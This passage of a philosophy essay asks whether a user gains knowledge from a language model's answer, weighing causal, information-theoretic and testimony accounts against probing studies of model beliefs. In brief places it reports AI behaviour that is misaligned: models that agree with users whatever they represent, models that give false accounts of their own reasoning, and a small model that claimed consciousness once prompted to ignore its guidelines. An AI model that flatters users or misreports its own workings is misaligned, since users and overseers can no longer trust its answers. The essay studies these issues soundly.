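At the first link, Canberra's being the capital *today* can't have caused any of the training text, because the text is older than Ana's question. Instead, the past decision to put the capital there led both to the reports in the text and to the present state of affairs. Goldman discusses a case with no such common cause. An honest friend tells Smith that Jones has always owned a Ford. The next day Jones sells the car, and an hour later he wins another Ford in a raffle. Smith still believes that Jones owns a Ford, and he is right, but only by coincidence. A language model can put its user in the same position. Suppose she asks for the surname of a town's mayor. The mayor named in the training text has since left office, and the successor happens to have the same surname. The user gets a true answer,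 but her belief isn't knowledge, even if the model's answer matches its internal representation.

In the absent case, the unusual link is the third or the fourth. If the model is merely guessing, either the fact left no trace in the weights or the trace did not contribute to the activations, so the chain is broken and Ana doesn't know. But Ana mentioned Canberra herself, perhaps because she had once heard that it was the capital. A model that tends to agree with its users would output "Yes", and Canberra's status would then be a cause of her belief through her own question. Goldman can still deny that she knows, because she thinks the answer draws on information about Australia when the model is only agreeing with her.

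The verdict is different if the model has a weak trace of the fact, which other text could override, as in Dies and colleagues' experiment with invented statements. If nothing overrides the trace this time, the causal chain is complete and Ana need not be mistaken about any part of it. She then knows the fact under Goldman's 1967 analysis, even though a few lines of nonsense in the prompt would have changed the model's answer.

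The opposed case involves an error in the fourth link, where the model represents the fact wrongly, and an unusual fifth link. If the false representation drove the output and some quirk reversed it, the case resembles the accidental double misprint. But the role-play experiments suggest that the false representation may not contribute to the answer. The model that plays a geologist could produce its true sentence about continents from what geologists have written, while its representation of the sentence as false affects only how it responds to a challenge. The facts would still cause the sentence, through the geologists' writing, without a second error to correct the first. The user would be wrong about a link only if she assumed that the model also represents the sentence as true.

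In the substitute case, the fourth link produces a representation of something other than the fact, such as what most sources say. People often know things in a similar way. Goldman says he knows that Lincoln was born in 1809, although he has forgotten where he learned it. He supposes that he once read it in an encyclopedia. The encyclopedia gave that date because it was correct, and memory preserved the belief. If most sources name Canberra because it is the capital, a model that represents only what they say still depends on the fact. Ana gets an important link wrong only if she supposes that the model grasps something about the matter beyond what its sources say. I doubt many users suppose this.

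In the false-explanation case, all six links leading to "Yes" are in order. Ana already believed the answer when she asked how the model had reached it, so her belief did not rest on the explanation, though it might later come to rest partly on it. Goldman compares a new cause of an existing belief to a fifth leg placed under a table that already stands on four. A false explanation would add no real support. The danger is greater for a user who withholds judgment until she has read the model's explanation, because she then reconstructs the chain from a false account.

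Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, proposes that a model's report about itself is testimonial evidence for an internal state only if that state "figures in the production of the report". Under this condition, an old tape of someone saying that it is raining is not testimonial evidence about today's weather, however sincere the speaker was, because today's weather played no part in producing it. To test whether a model's report meets the condition, researchers would keep the prompt the same, change the internal state and see whether the report changes.

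Šekrst traced where small models' denials of consciousness come from. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in one 383-billion-token collection used for the first stage of training. It appears about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a newer collection, and 2,664 times per billion in the sample conversations used to train OLMo 2 further. The finished OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. People who rank a model's answers see only the text, so they would not have caught a false denial. Šekrst concludes that the causal condition has not been met, which is a weaker claim than that no internal state contributes to the reports. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so it's uncertain how far the result extends to the much larger ones that people use.

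Someone ranking answers to Ana's question about capitals can look in an atlas, but can't tell from the text alone whether a model has described its own steps correctly. The same training can therefore connect a model's answers to the facts about Australia without connecting its explanations to its computation.

### False assumptions about the middle

Ana may assume that a correct representation lies behind the model's "Yes". If she is wrong, this may not prevent her from knowing, because Goldman allows some false assumptions. If Smith believes that someone in his office owns a Ford because he thinks that both Jones and Brown do, he can know this even if only Jones does. Similarly, if someone relies on 17 background assumptions and one is false, the other 16 may be enough for knowledge.

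These cases are easy because the believer has a true ground as well as a false one. In a harder case from Warfield (2005), a speaker counts 53 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts are enough. Only 52 people are there, because one changed seats during the count and was counted twice. The speaker's sole explicit premise is false, yet he seems to know that he has enough handouts. Warfield concludes that people can gain knowledge from a false premise. If so, Ana might also gain knowledge despite her mistake about the model.

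Ball and Blome-Tillmann, in *Inferential Knowledge, Counter Closure, and Cognition*, agree that the speaker knows, but deny that his knowledge comes from the falsehood. They defend the principle that anyone who knows a conclusion by deducing it from premises must know those premises too. On their view, the speaker knows that his count came to 53, which supports both the false claim that exactly 53 people are present and the weaker truth it entails, that there are 53 "give or take a few". They hold that his conclusion rests on the weaker claim, which he knows without consciously thinking of it.

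Ball and Blome-Tillmann apply the same analysis to a case by Fitelson. A man's watch reads 2:58, so he believes that it is exactly 2:58 and infers that it is approximately 2:58. It is actually 2:56. They say his knowledge rests on what the watch reads, and if someone told him that it wasn't exactly 2:58, he would still believe that it was approximately 2:58. They add that the true ground must actually influence the person's thinking. Someone whose evidence is one observation short of knowledge doesn't gain knowledge from an observation she has forgotten, even if she could recall it.

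Whichever view is right, a false premise seems harmless only when a truth close to it would support the conclusion by itself. Ana starts from the true belief that the model answered "Yes", whereas Goldman's newspaper reader starts from the false belief that the paper reported the event. Ana's false premise is that the model answered from a representation of Canberra as the capital. The weaker claim would be something like "the model's answer depends on how things are in Australia". In the substitute case, or in an opposed case where the reversal is regular, this claim can be true and her belief can rest on it. If the answer was a guess or the result of an accidental reversal, the weaker claim is false too, and the answer gives her no nearby truth to support her belief.

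We could try the watch test on Ana by asking whether she would keep her belief if someone told her that the model represents the statement as false. Her answer would be harder to interpret than in the watch case. Someone who learns that it isn't exactly 2:58 can still trust the watch to be roughly right, but learning about the mismatch gives Ana a new reason to doubt the model. She might then give up her belief even if it had never rested on an assumption about representations.

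### Dretske's information-based account

Goldman's account requires the believer to reconstruct the causal chain, which is a demanding condition that Dretske's account doesn't impose. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske 1983) summarises his 1981 book, which describes knowledge as belief produced by information. Jaeger (2004) gives the definition more exactly: a person knows that something has a property if and only if she believes that it does, and the information that it does causes or sustains her belief. Dretske calls this an account of perceptual knowledge, but he thinks that information can also pass through gauges, computers and printed pages, so we can ask whether it reaches Ana.

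A signal r carries the information that s is F when:

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows. A car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left if the probability that some is left, given the reading, is 1. The relation must also be lawful. My thermometer carries information about the temperature of my room because it wouldn't read 72°F unless the room were at 72°F. It carries no information about the temperature of your room, even if your room also happens to be at 72°F.

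Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. With a lower threshold, such as 0.9, a signal could carry two pieces of information separately but fail to carry their conjunction. Information would also get lost as it was passed along. If each of two links is 91% reliable and their errors are independent, both work only about 83% of the time, so the message could fall below the threshold even though each link meets it. Finally, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red.

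Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objects that this requirement makes Dretske's theory apply to an idealised world rather than the real one. If each of the six links in Ana's chain works 99% of the time, independently of the others, all six work together only about 94% of the time. On a strict reading of the requirement, the model's "Yes" would therefore carry no information about Australia, and neither would most human testimony. Dretske answers that only relevant possibilities of error count, but this leaves the problem of saying which ones are relevant.

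Information theory also measures information by degree, and this gives an exact result about mismatches. Let W be how things are in the world, H the model's full internal state and Y its answer. Keep Ana's question fixed and let W range over the ways history might have gone. The *mutual information* between W and Y is the average amount, in bits, that the answer reveals about the world:

I(W;Y) = Σ P(w,y) log₂ [P(w,y) / (P(w)P(y))]

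If the world can affect the answer only through the full internal state, then:

I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;H)

This is the *data processing inequality*. To prove it, divide the information that H and Y jointly give about W in two ways:

I(W;H,Y) = I(W;H) + I(W;Y|H) = I(W;Y) + I(W;H|Y)

I(W;Y|H) is zero because, once H is known, the answer adds no information about the world. So I(W;H) equals I(W;Y) plus I(W;H|Y), and the last term can't be negative.

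Suppose that Australia was equally likely to have chosen Canberra as its capital or not, and that developers train a model in each possible history. For simplicity, let H be just an internal verdict on whether Canberra is the capital.

| | Internal verdict correct | Output agrees with verdict | Answer correct | I(W;H) | I(W;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy model | 90% | 90% | 82% | 0.53 bits | 0.32 bits |
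| Inverting model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The noisy model loses information between the verdict and the answer. In 1% of histories, both steps go wrong and the answer is true, which makes it an accidental opposed case. Every answer from the inverting model is true and is an opposed case. In that model, the pattern we would label "false" occurs only when the statement is true.

A mismatch can therefore change how information is represented, but it can't create information. If Ana's "Yes" carries information about Australia's capital, the model's full internal state carries at least as much, even if it represents the matter wrongly. A similar result follows from Dretske's stricter definition, which requires the probability that Canberra is the capital, given "Yes", to be 1. That probability is an average of the probabilities given each internal state that could have produced "Yes",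 and the average is 1 only if every one of them is 1. So each of those states must also carry the information that Canberra is the capital. Dretske can accept that a state carries this information while representing the matter wrongly, because he distinguishes the information a state carries, which can't be false, from what the state has acquired the role of representing, which can be.

An absent case in which the full state holds no information about the capital therefore can't give Ana any either. Such a case is difficult to find with a probe. A probe's reading Q depends only on H, so I(W;Q) ≤ I(W;H), but the inequality doesn't determine whether Q or Y carries more information about W. The probe may miss something that the answer reflects, as Liu and colleagues' combined predictions suggested. A probe that reads one layer also misses any stored fact that the weights of later layers add.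 The model may therefore have information about Canberra despite a blank reading at layer 24, and its "Yes" may carry some even when the probe reads "false".

Dretske's and Goldman's accounts can disagree about the regular double reversal. On Dretske's account, the reader of that newspaper can know what happened, because the printed sentence depends lawfully on the event and the reader doesn't have to reconstruct the route between them. Goldman's account requires the reader to reconstruct the important links, so whether the reader knows depends on whether the reversals are among them. Both accounts deny that the reader knows when the double reversal is accidental.

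### Difficulties for causal accounts

Mathematical truths are a problem for causal accounts because numbers don't seem to cause anything. Goldman limits his analysis to empirical claims and thinks the traditional definition, justified true belief, is adequate for the rest. Claude's answer that 36 + 59 = 95 therefore falls outside his theory, although a user who learns the sum from Claude seems to learn it in much the same way Ana learns about Canberra. Dretske's definition doesn't help either. The probability that 36 + 59 = 95 is already 1 before any signal arrives, so no signal can carry that information.

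General truths are also difficult for the causal theory. Goldman counts the fact that all men are mortal as a cause of someone's belief in it, because that fact is logically related to the individual deaths the person has seen. This saves the theory, but the theory explains less as its notion of a cause gets broader.

The opposite problem is a causal chain that doesn't produce knowledge. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes Henry, who points out a barn to his son while driving through the countryside. It is a real barn, in full view, and Henry has excellent eyesight. But he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. If one of them had stood there instead, he would have called it a barn too. Most people who hear this become reluctant to say that Henry knows, even though the barn caused his belief through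 ordinary vision. "My old causal analysis cannot handle the problem either," Goldman writes, and he gives up the requirement that the fact be causally connected to the belief.

He instead requires that the person be able to distinguish the actual situation from any relevant one in which the belief is false. Suppose Sam sees Judy in the street and recognises her, but her identical twin Trudy might well have been there instead. If Sam would have mistaken Trudy for Judy, he doesn't know that he is looking at Judy.

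Ana could be in Henry's position. Suppose the model's "Yes" comes from an accurate record of what people have written about Canberra, but the model also associates Australia so strongly with Sydney that it would have output "Yes" if she had asked about Sydney. Her causal chain is intact, but neither she nor the model's answer distinguishes the real capital from a false one. Suppose instead that the model makes mistakes only about the birthplaces of obscure people. Goldman raises a question like whether those mistakes threaten Ana's knowledge when he asks whether Henry's knowledge would be at risk if the only fake barns were in Sweden. He leaves open whether there is always a correct answer about which alternatives are relevant. Later conditions on knowledge, such as safety and sensitivity, also concern what would happen in other situations.

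The history of the training text creates a related problem. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that "causal descent isn't enough by itself" to make a model's output answerable to the facts. A model learns patterns from propaganda just as it does from records of measurements, but people may have corrected the propaganda to suit a party line or an audience rather than to fit the facts. Reynolds argues that the output is answerable to the facts only if people corrected the training text by checking it against the facts, and the effects of those corrections survive training. Writing about Canberra probably meets this condition, because readers would soon report the error if an atlas named Sydney as Australia's capital.

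Even then, the corrections all date from before the model's training ended. If Australia moved its capital tomorrow, the news would not reach a model that had already been trained unless someone supplied it or the model could look it up. Reynolds calls a current route of this kind *live* answerability. The framework is meant to explain and predict where models succeed and fail, not to define knowledge, and its main predictions still need testing. Goldman had to set mathematics aside, but this framework covers it because a proof checker can catch a wrong step without any causal contact with numbers.

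## Accounts on which the source must know

On the causal accounts, Ana can know that Canberra is the capital even if the model doesn't, as long as the right causal links connect the fact to her belief. Many philosophers of testimony require more than these links. On the *transmission account*, Ana can gain this knowledge from the model's word only if the model has it too.

Baggio, in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, states the principle exactly. Suppose that:

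1. a hearer believes p solely on the basis of a speaker's testimony that p, and
2. the hearer knows p.

It follows that the speaker knows p.

Because of the word "solely", the principle doesn't apply to Ana if she also remembers Canberra from a school atlas, since that memory may give her the knowledge by itself.

The principle allows no exceptions, so a single hearer who gains knowledge from a speaker who lacks that knowledge is enough to refute the principle. Yu (2026), in *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, a master's thesis from the University of Vienna, distinguishes it from weaker claims, such as that speakers usually know what they say or that they ought to. Those claims could be true even if the principle is false.

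A speaker's knowledge may also not be enough. *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman 2019) collects cases in which a speaker knows something and says it, but the hearer doesn't come to know it. In one case, from Lackey, Jill has seen an orca while boating and tells Phil, who has good reason to trust her. But Jill wants to promote a whale-watching business and would have told him the same thing if she had seen nothing. A model that correctly represents Canberra as the capital but tends to agree with its users could be like Jill, since it might have given the same answer whatever it represented.

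### Why the source might have to know

Robert Audi's reason for the principle is the thought behind the bucket brigade, that a speaker can't give away what she doesn't have.

Tyler Burge's reason is that testimony serves to preserve a rational source's entitlement to a claim, not to create one, so a hearer can't receive an entitlement that no one had to begin with. Lackey's *Testimonial knowledge and transmission* (1999) describes a common picture on which testimony resembles memory. If you learned last year that the bakery closes on Mondays, memory can preserve that knowledge until today, but if you only guessed it, remembering the guess doesn't turn it into knowledge.

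Another argument for the transmission principle is that it rules out luck. If Gretchen knows that the bakery is closed, she is not right by accident, so neither are you when you believe her. Yu takes this concern seriously but argues that a speaker's knowledge is only one way to rule out luck. A dependable institution might also do so, such as a railway whose staff read out departure times they have never thought about. If so, the argument supports only a weaker requirement, that something reliably connect the hearer with the truth.

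### A first knower somewhere in the chain

Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, describe Rupert, who has laryngitis and a broken internet connection. His eight-year-old son Ian phones the provider for him and repeats the instructions, which Ian doesn't understand. Rupert learns how to fix the connection, though Ian never knew how. A defender of the view that the source must know can answer that Ian didn't testify but was more like a voice message, and that the knowledge came from the person at the other end of the line.

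Paul Faulkner defends a weaker version of this idea, that a hearer knows something by testimony only if some earlier speaker in the chain knew it. A stricter version, which Lackey attributes to Michael Dummett, requires the first speaker to have known it other than by testimony, for instance by seeing it. Faulkner's central point is that someone else's good position to know it must explain the hearer's knowledge, but that person need not be the one who told her.

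These principles assume a chain with one speaker at each link, but Ana's answer comes from many texts. Suppose 1,000 training texts name Canberra as the capital, and 900 of their writers knew this while the other 100 guessed. No single person is the first speaker, and removing any one text would leave the answer unchanged. Faulkner's principle requires only that some earlier speaker knew. This seems too weak, since it would be met even if 999 of the writers had guessed and only one knew.

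His central point suggests that a better test is whether the writers' knowledge explains the model's answer. It probably does when the answer is Canberra, because the texts agree on Australia's capital and people who were guessing would have named different cities. Texts that repeat a popular myth may agree only because their writers copied one another. If the myth happened to be true, thousands of sources could state it even though the person who started it didn't know it.

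An answer that appears in none of the training texts raises a different problem. Suppose one text gives the village where a botanist was born, another gives the county the village belonged to, and no one has read both. A model combines them and correctly names the county where the botanist was born. No earlier speaker knew this, so on Faulkner's principle the user can't know it by testimony, although she could have worked it out from the same two texts.

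Burge's later view handles this better. According to Graham and Bachman, he suggested in 2013 that different people in a chain can each hold part of the knowledge that supports the hearer's belief. Here, one writer knew the village and the other knew the county. Baggio's example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is harder. Biologists already knew the physical principles behind protein folding, but in practice they couldn't use them to work out many of the structures. The human knowledge in the chain was incomplete, and the system supplied the step that no one could take. Whether a user can know the result then depends on whether the system can contribute to knowledge without having any.

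### What a model would need in order to believe

Most philosophers think a person can't know something without believing it. Carter and Nickel call this assumption reasonably uncontroversial. A model that can't believe anything therefore can't satisfy the original principle.

Economists can find out what a person believes by offering bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not be motivated by them. Researchers can, however, look inside a model far more easily than inside a person. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore proposes looking for an internal representation that distinguishes true sentences from false ones and that the model uses to produce its output. It gives four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

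*Accuracy* requires the marks to be mostly correct on questions where the model should have true beliefs. "Paris is in France" is a suitable test, while a disputed claim in economics isn't. The criterion is included because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. But accuracy is not sufficient, because on any usable set of test questions, many other properties go along with truth, such as being easy to verify online. *Still no lie detector for language models*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, examined a probing method whose test sentences contained no negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, the probe's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they had also trained it on other negated sentences.

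*Coherence* requires the marks to fit together. If a model gives "Canberra is the capital" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Canberra is not the capital" about 0.1, and it should give "Canberra is the capital and Paris is in France" no more than 0.9. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its mark. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answers. However, properties other than truth can also be coherent. The claims that are true in a detailed novel may fit together perfectly, so a representation of what is true in the novel could pass the test.

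*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading the marks to work across subjects, from cities to numbers. Otherwise, researchers couldn't use the method on questions whose answers they don't already know. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction of truth in a model's activations seemed to differ between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a more sophisticated method might still reveal a uniform pattern.

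*Use* requires the model to draw on the marks when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then change its internal mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If it now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the mark. Tests like this are difficult to design in general because the same belief can lead to different outputs. For example, a model that aimed to deceive would benefit from true beliefs just as an honest one would.

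In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer and on single *attention heads*, the units that carry out attention within a layer.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong in large models |
| Use | Pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed behaviour |
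| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Training on diverse data gave truth directions that held across subjects |

The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have states like belief on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly counts a state as a belief if it functions as one. This is better evidence than earlier probes provided, particularly about whether models use the representations. But coherence was moderate, so a model could still mark "Canberra is the capital" as true and a reworded version as false. And even if changing a representation can change a model's behaviour, a particular answer may not have come from that representation.

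Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for reading beliefs from a model's internal states are too fragile and that researchers need to ground them in behaviour. On that view, if a model treats Canberra as Australia's capital in every conversation, a probe that classifies that claim as false is weak evidence that the model believes otherwise.

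Even a model that meets all four criteria may have a true belief that isn't knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable given its evidence, but chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains success. That choice is sensible for measuring belief, but it leaves out much of what separates knowledge from a lucky true belief. To show that a model knows Canberra is Australia's capital, researchers would also have to show that it represents this because of good evidence in its training text.

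### What the principle implies for the four cases

If models have no beliefs, the principle implies that Ana can't know the capital solely from the model's testimony, whether or not its internal representation matches its answer. A mismatch makes a difference to whether she knows it only if models can sometimes know things.

Suppose they can. In the absent case, the model has no settled representation of the fact, so it doesn't believe that Canberra is the capital, and Ana doesn't know it from the model. It is less clear whether the model believes the fact when it has a weak representation that unrelated text can override. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must be stable over time, but suggest it might be reasonable to expect some stability within a single conversation. By that standard, many of the answers that Dies and colleagues overturned with invented statements would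 not have expressed beliefs.

In the opposed case, it is harder to say what the model believes. An isolated false mark could be a false belief if the model marks most other sentences correctly and uses the marks. But Herrmann and Levinstein see little point in calling a representation a belief if it is often wrong and its errors don't affect performance. So the model either believes that Canberra isn't the capital or has no belief about it. Either way, it doesn't know that Canberra is the capital, and the principle implies that Ana can't learn this solely from the model's word.

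In the substitute case, the model may know that most sources name Canberra. Carter and Nickel discuss a proposal by Sebastian Kletzl that fits this case. When a lecturer on Plato's *Parmenides* makes a claim from the dialogue, her audience understands it as what Plato wrote, even if she doesn't add "according to Plato". If the model's "Yes" similarly meant "according to most sources, yes", the model could know what it asserted, and Ana could learn from it that most sources name Canberra. To go on to form a belief about the capital, she would also have to trust the sources, and Carter and Nickel doubt that standard transmission accounts cover this further step.

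The false-explanation case is easier. People can know something and be wrong about how they learned it. If the model knows that Canberra is the capital, it still knows this when it gives a false account of how it reached the answer, and Ana can still get that knowledge from it. But she can't learn from the false account how the model reached the answer.

Under Faulkner's weaker principle, the model's own beliefs matter much less. Ana can know the capital in the absent, opposed or substitute case if the "Yes" comes from people who knew it and transmits their knowledge to her. She still doesn't know it if the answer was a guess, because knowledgeable writers played no part in producing it.

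### Stella and Bertha

Lackey's best-known counterexample to the original principle is Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade. Stella believes in creationism and thinks evolutionary theory is false, though she admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and that her belief rests on faith. Because she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence best supports, she consults reliable sources in the library, prepares careful notes and tells her pupils, "Modern-day Homo sapiens evolved from Homo erectus." She never mentions her own view. The pupils believe her and now seem to know something that Stella doesn't, because she doesn't believe it.

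Stella's belief is wrong, but her sources are reliable and she follows them out of a sense of duty. A model in the opposed case, such as the one playing a geologist, could be similar if its answer came from accurate training text and its false representation had no influence on the answer. But Stella understands the evidence and chooses to report it, whereas a model may produce the same sentence without doing either.

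Bertha is a closer parallel because she also has to be wrong about the fact she reports. After a head injury, she began lying about the wild animals she saw. Her parents took her to a neurosurgeon, Dr. Jones, who found a lesion in her brain but couldn't repair it. Instead, he created a second lesion to make her lies consistent and match them with equally consistent misperceptions. Now, nearly every time Bertha sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and says it was a deer, and nearly every time she sees a giraffe, she believes it is an elephant and says it was a giraffe. Dr. Jones told no one. Yesterday Bertha saw a deer and told a man about it, and he believed her.

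Bertha believes the animal was a horse and means to deceive this man. But she would hardly ever say "deer" unless she had seen one. Lackey concludes that the man knows there was a deer, because a speaker's statement must be reliable but the speaker needn't believe it. Zimmerman (2008), in a review of Lackey's book *Learning from Words*, agrees that people can learn facts from speakers who don't believe what they say, provided the testimony is reliable, safe and sensitive. Roughly, the testimony must usually be true, it couldn't easily have been false, and the speaker wouldn't have given it if it were false.

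In both Bertha's case and the opposed case, a false inner state lies behind a true statement, and the hearer can't detect it. If a model regularly represented truths as false and regularly stated the opposite of what it represented, its user would be in much the same position as the man who believed Bertha. Anyone who thinks the man knows about the deer would have a good reason to think the user knows too.

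Bertha's true report depends on her false belief, since she says "deer" *because* she believes she saw a horse. In a model, by contrast, the false representation may have no influence on the answer. No experiment so far has found a model that regularly turns false representations into true answers.

Two errors are also much more likely to cancel by accident when the answer is yes or no. Suppose Bertha knows ten kinds of animal, mistakes a deer for a horse and then lies by naming one of the other nine at random. She has a one in nine chance of saying "deer". A model that represents "Canberra is the capital" as false and outputs the opposite is certain to be right. So a correct report from Bertha is some evidence that her errors match, but a correct "Yes" from a model in the opposed case is no evidence of a regular pattern. To establish one, researchers would have to check many questions, including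 some where the right answer is "No".

Yu thinks that another of Lackey's cases, about Millicent, is a clearer counterexample than either of these. A neurosurgeon falsely tells Millicent that her vision isn't working properly. She has good reason to believe him, but she goes on trusting her eyes. She sees a badger in a field and tells her friend Bradley, who knows nothing about the surgeon's warning. That warning gives Millicent a defeater, so she doesn't know that there was a badger. Bradley doesn't have that defeater, and it seems he can know. Millicent believes what she says and saw the badger herself, which makes it harder to object that Bradley has no proper source.

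### From a disbelieving teacher to a machine without beliefs

Baggio argues that these cases extend to AI systems. One of his examples, taken from Federica Malfatti, is Lilith, a high-school science teacher who denies that people cause climate change but prepares a seminar from good sources and accurately explains the scientific consensus to her students. Another is HealthBot-X, an imaginary diagnostic system that has no beliefs. In this example, Tom has had muscle weakness, chronic pain and episodes of paralysis for more than five years, and no doctor could explain them. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and medical history into the system, which suggests a rare disorder, Stiff-Person Syndrome, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors accept the suggestion and eventually confirm the diagnosis.

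Baggio argues that the cases of Stella, Lilith and HealthBot-X have the same structure. In each, a source without the relevant belief gives out information, and someone with a good basis for accepting it gains knowledge or understanding. He supports this by imagining the sources changing places. If HealthBot-X taught Stella's class from the same materials, her pupils would learn just as much. If Stella could process Tom's data as well as HealthBot-X does, his doctors could learn from her even if she rejected the diagnosis. The source's competence in its role is what matters, so anyone who accepts that Stella's pupils gain knowledge should accept that a machine's users can too.

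This is a good argument against treating a lack of belief as a problem for machines alone. But Stella has excellent grounds for accepting evolution even though she doesn't believe it, while a machine may have only reliable outputs. Stephen Wright, whose view Graham and Bachman describe, thinks that Stella's justification passes to her pupils and explains how they know. If he is right, a machine would also need such a justification, and reliable outputs might not count as one. Baggio's comparison is therefore most convincing to someone who already thinks that reliability explains why Stella's pupils know.

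The medical story is also a poor test of the word "solely". Tom's doctors have their own training, review the system's suggestion and have an antibody test to confirm it. Baggio replies that they first gain a basic understanding from the system alone and a deeper one from the test. He may be right, but a doctor who judges a suggestion plausible is already using what she knows about medicine. Ana's simple "Yes" fits the principle better, if she has nothing else to go on.

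The comparison suggests that it may not matter whether a source disbelieves what it conveys, like Lilith, or has no beliefs at all, like HealthBot-X. If so, the opposed case is no worse for Ana than the absent case, as long as the model produces its answers equally reliably in both.

### Can the principle survive?

Yu considers several ways to defend the principle, one of which is to find the missing knowledge elsewhere in the chain. Stella didn't know that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but the people who wrote her library books did. Defending the principle this way means accepting that the original version is false and adopting Faulkner's instead. Carter and Nickel respond with the case of Bella, a creationist researcher who finds remarkable fossils and writes a report that she shows only to Stella. Neither Bella nor Stella believes the report's conclusion. But human evolution is common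 scientific knowledge, so Stella would also have learned about it from sources who do believe it.

Their improved case removes those other sources. A physicist observes a particle that had existed only in theory. Two others repeat the experiment for the journal *Nature* and confirm the result, but all three refuse to believe it because it contradicts their religion. Stella then teaches the result to a high-school physics class. Her pupils seem to learn that the particle exists, although no one in the chain knew it. The case works only if no editor at *Nature* came to believe the result before Stella read it. But it is a serious problem for Faulkner's principle, and it resembles a model giving an answer that no training text contains.

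A defender of the principle could also appeal to Burge's dispersed knowledge or Wright's justification. Neither fits Bertha's case easily, because she was the only one who saw the deer and she mistook it for a horse. Dr. Jones knows how her errors work but not that she saw a deer. If the man who believed her has knowledge, it seems to come from a reliable process in which no one knew the fact. In Ana's case, the knowledge is much easier to find elsewhere because many people know Australia's capital. With models, the hard cases are those in which the model is the first to reach an answer.

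Another defence is that the hearer also relies on background evidence. Audi and Elizabeth Fricker point out that a hearer can treat a statement as a reliable sign, much as someone might use an animal's behaviour to predict the weather, and that the speaker doesn't have to know anything for this to work. Audi uses this to pose a dilemma about teachers like Stella. If her pupils rely entirely on her word, they don't know what she tells them, because she might teach whatever the school required. If they also have reason to think that the school teaches only truths, they may know it, but not by testimony alone.

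The first half of the dilemma fits Stella poorly, since Lackey describes her as committed to the evidence, not to the school's instructions. Graham and Bachman report a reply to the second half. If a pupil simply trusts a teacher who knows the subject, and Stella replaces that teacher, nothing in the pupil's mind changes. So if he was relying on the teacher's word before, he still is.

Ana, however, may be one of the many people who have used a model often enough to have some idea of how well it answers simple questions. If she relies on that experience, her belief doesn't rest solely on the model's testimony, and the principle doesn't apply to it. The defence then protects the principle but makes it irrelevant to many users. The principle would still apply to someone who trusts a model on first use without any idea of its record.

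A defender could also call the source a mere conduit, like Ian on the telephone. Baggio gives two of Lackey's replies. First, whoever wrote Stella's teaching materials might have been a creationist too, and the materials would still be good. Second, if Stella had believed what she taught, people would have credited her with helping her pupils to know it, so denying her that credit because she doesn't believe it assumes what the defender has to prove. The second reply is weaker, because a defender thinks belief is exactly what makes someone a source rather than a conduit. The first is stronger, but it works only if no one earlier in the chain knew the facts.

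Ana could still gain knowledge if the model were a conduit. Rupert learned how to fix his internet connection through Ian, and a model that repeats a sentence from an atlas could pass on the mapmaker's knowledge in the same way. A model is less like a conduit when it combines several texts or diagnoses a patient, because then no one earlier in the chain has said what it tells the user.

Fricker and Faulkner also argue that a hearer who trusts a speaker takes her to know what she says, so if she doesn't know it, he relies on a false belief that prevents him from knowing it too. This argument assumes that knowledge can't rest on a falsehood, which Warfield's handout and watch cases give reason to doubt. It also assumes that trusting a model means taking it to know, but Ana may only expect its answer to be right.

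The last defence is to define "testimonial knowledge" as knowledge that a hearer receives from a speaker who has it, so that no case could refute the principle. Lackey asks why a believing teacher's pupils and Stella's pupils should have two different kinds of knowledge if a single account can explain both. Even if Ana's belief doesn't count as testimonial knowledge in this narrow sense, she may still know that Canberra is the capital.

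## Accounts on which reliable words are enough

If Stella's pupils can learn about human evolution from a teacher who rejects it, something other than her knowledge must separate their belief from a lucky guess. Lackey says it is the reliability of Stella's statement. If the same standard applies to a language model, Ana needs the model's "Yes" to be reliable, and a mismatch with its internal representations matters only if it makes the answer less reliable.

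### The statement view

Lackey's *statement view* sets conditions on the statement, the hearer and the surroundings. The statement must be reliable or otherwise likely to lead to the truth, and a hearer's good reasons can't make up for a statement that isn't. Zimmerman recounts her example of Fred, who has excellent reasons to trust Helen. Helen tells him, sincerely but wrongly, that her friend Lucy is an expert on birds. Lucy then tells him, correctly, that albatrosses have the largest wingspan of any wild bird. In the version Lackey gave Marshall, the speaker believes this only from wishful thinking and is generally incompetent and insincere. Lackey concludes that Fred isn't justified in believing what Lucy said.

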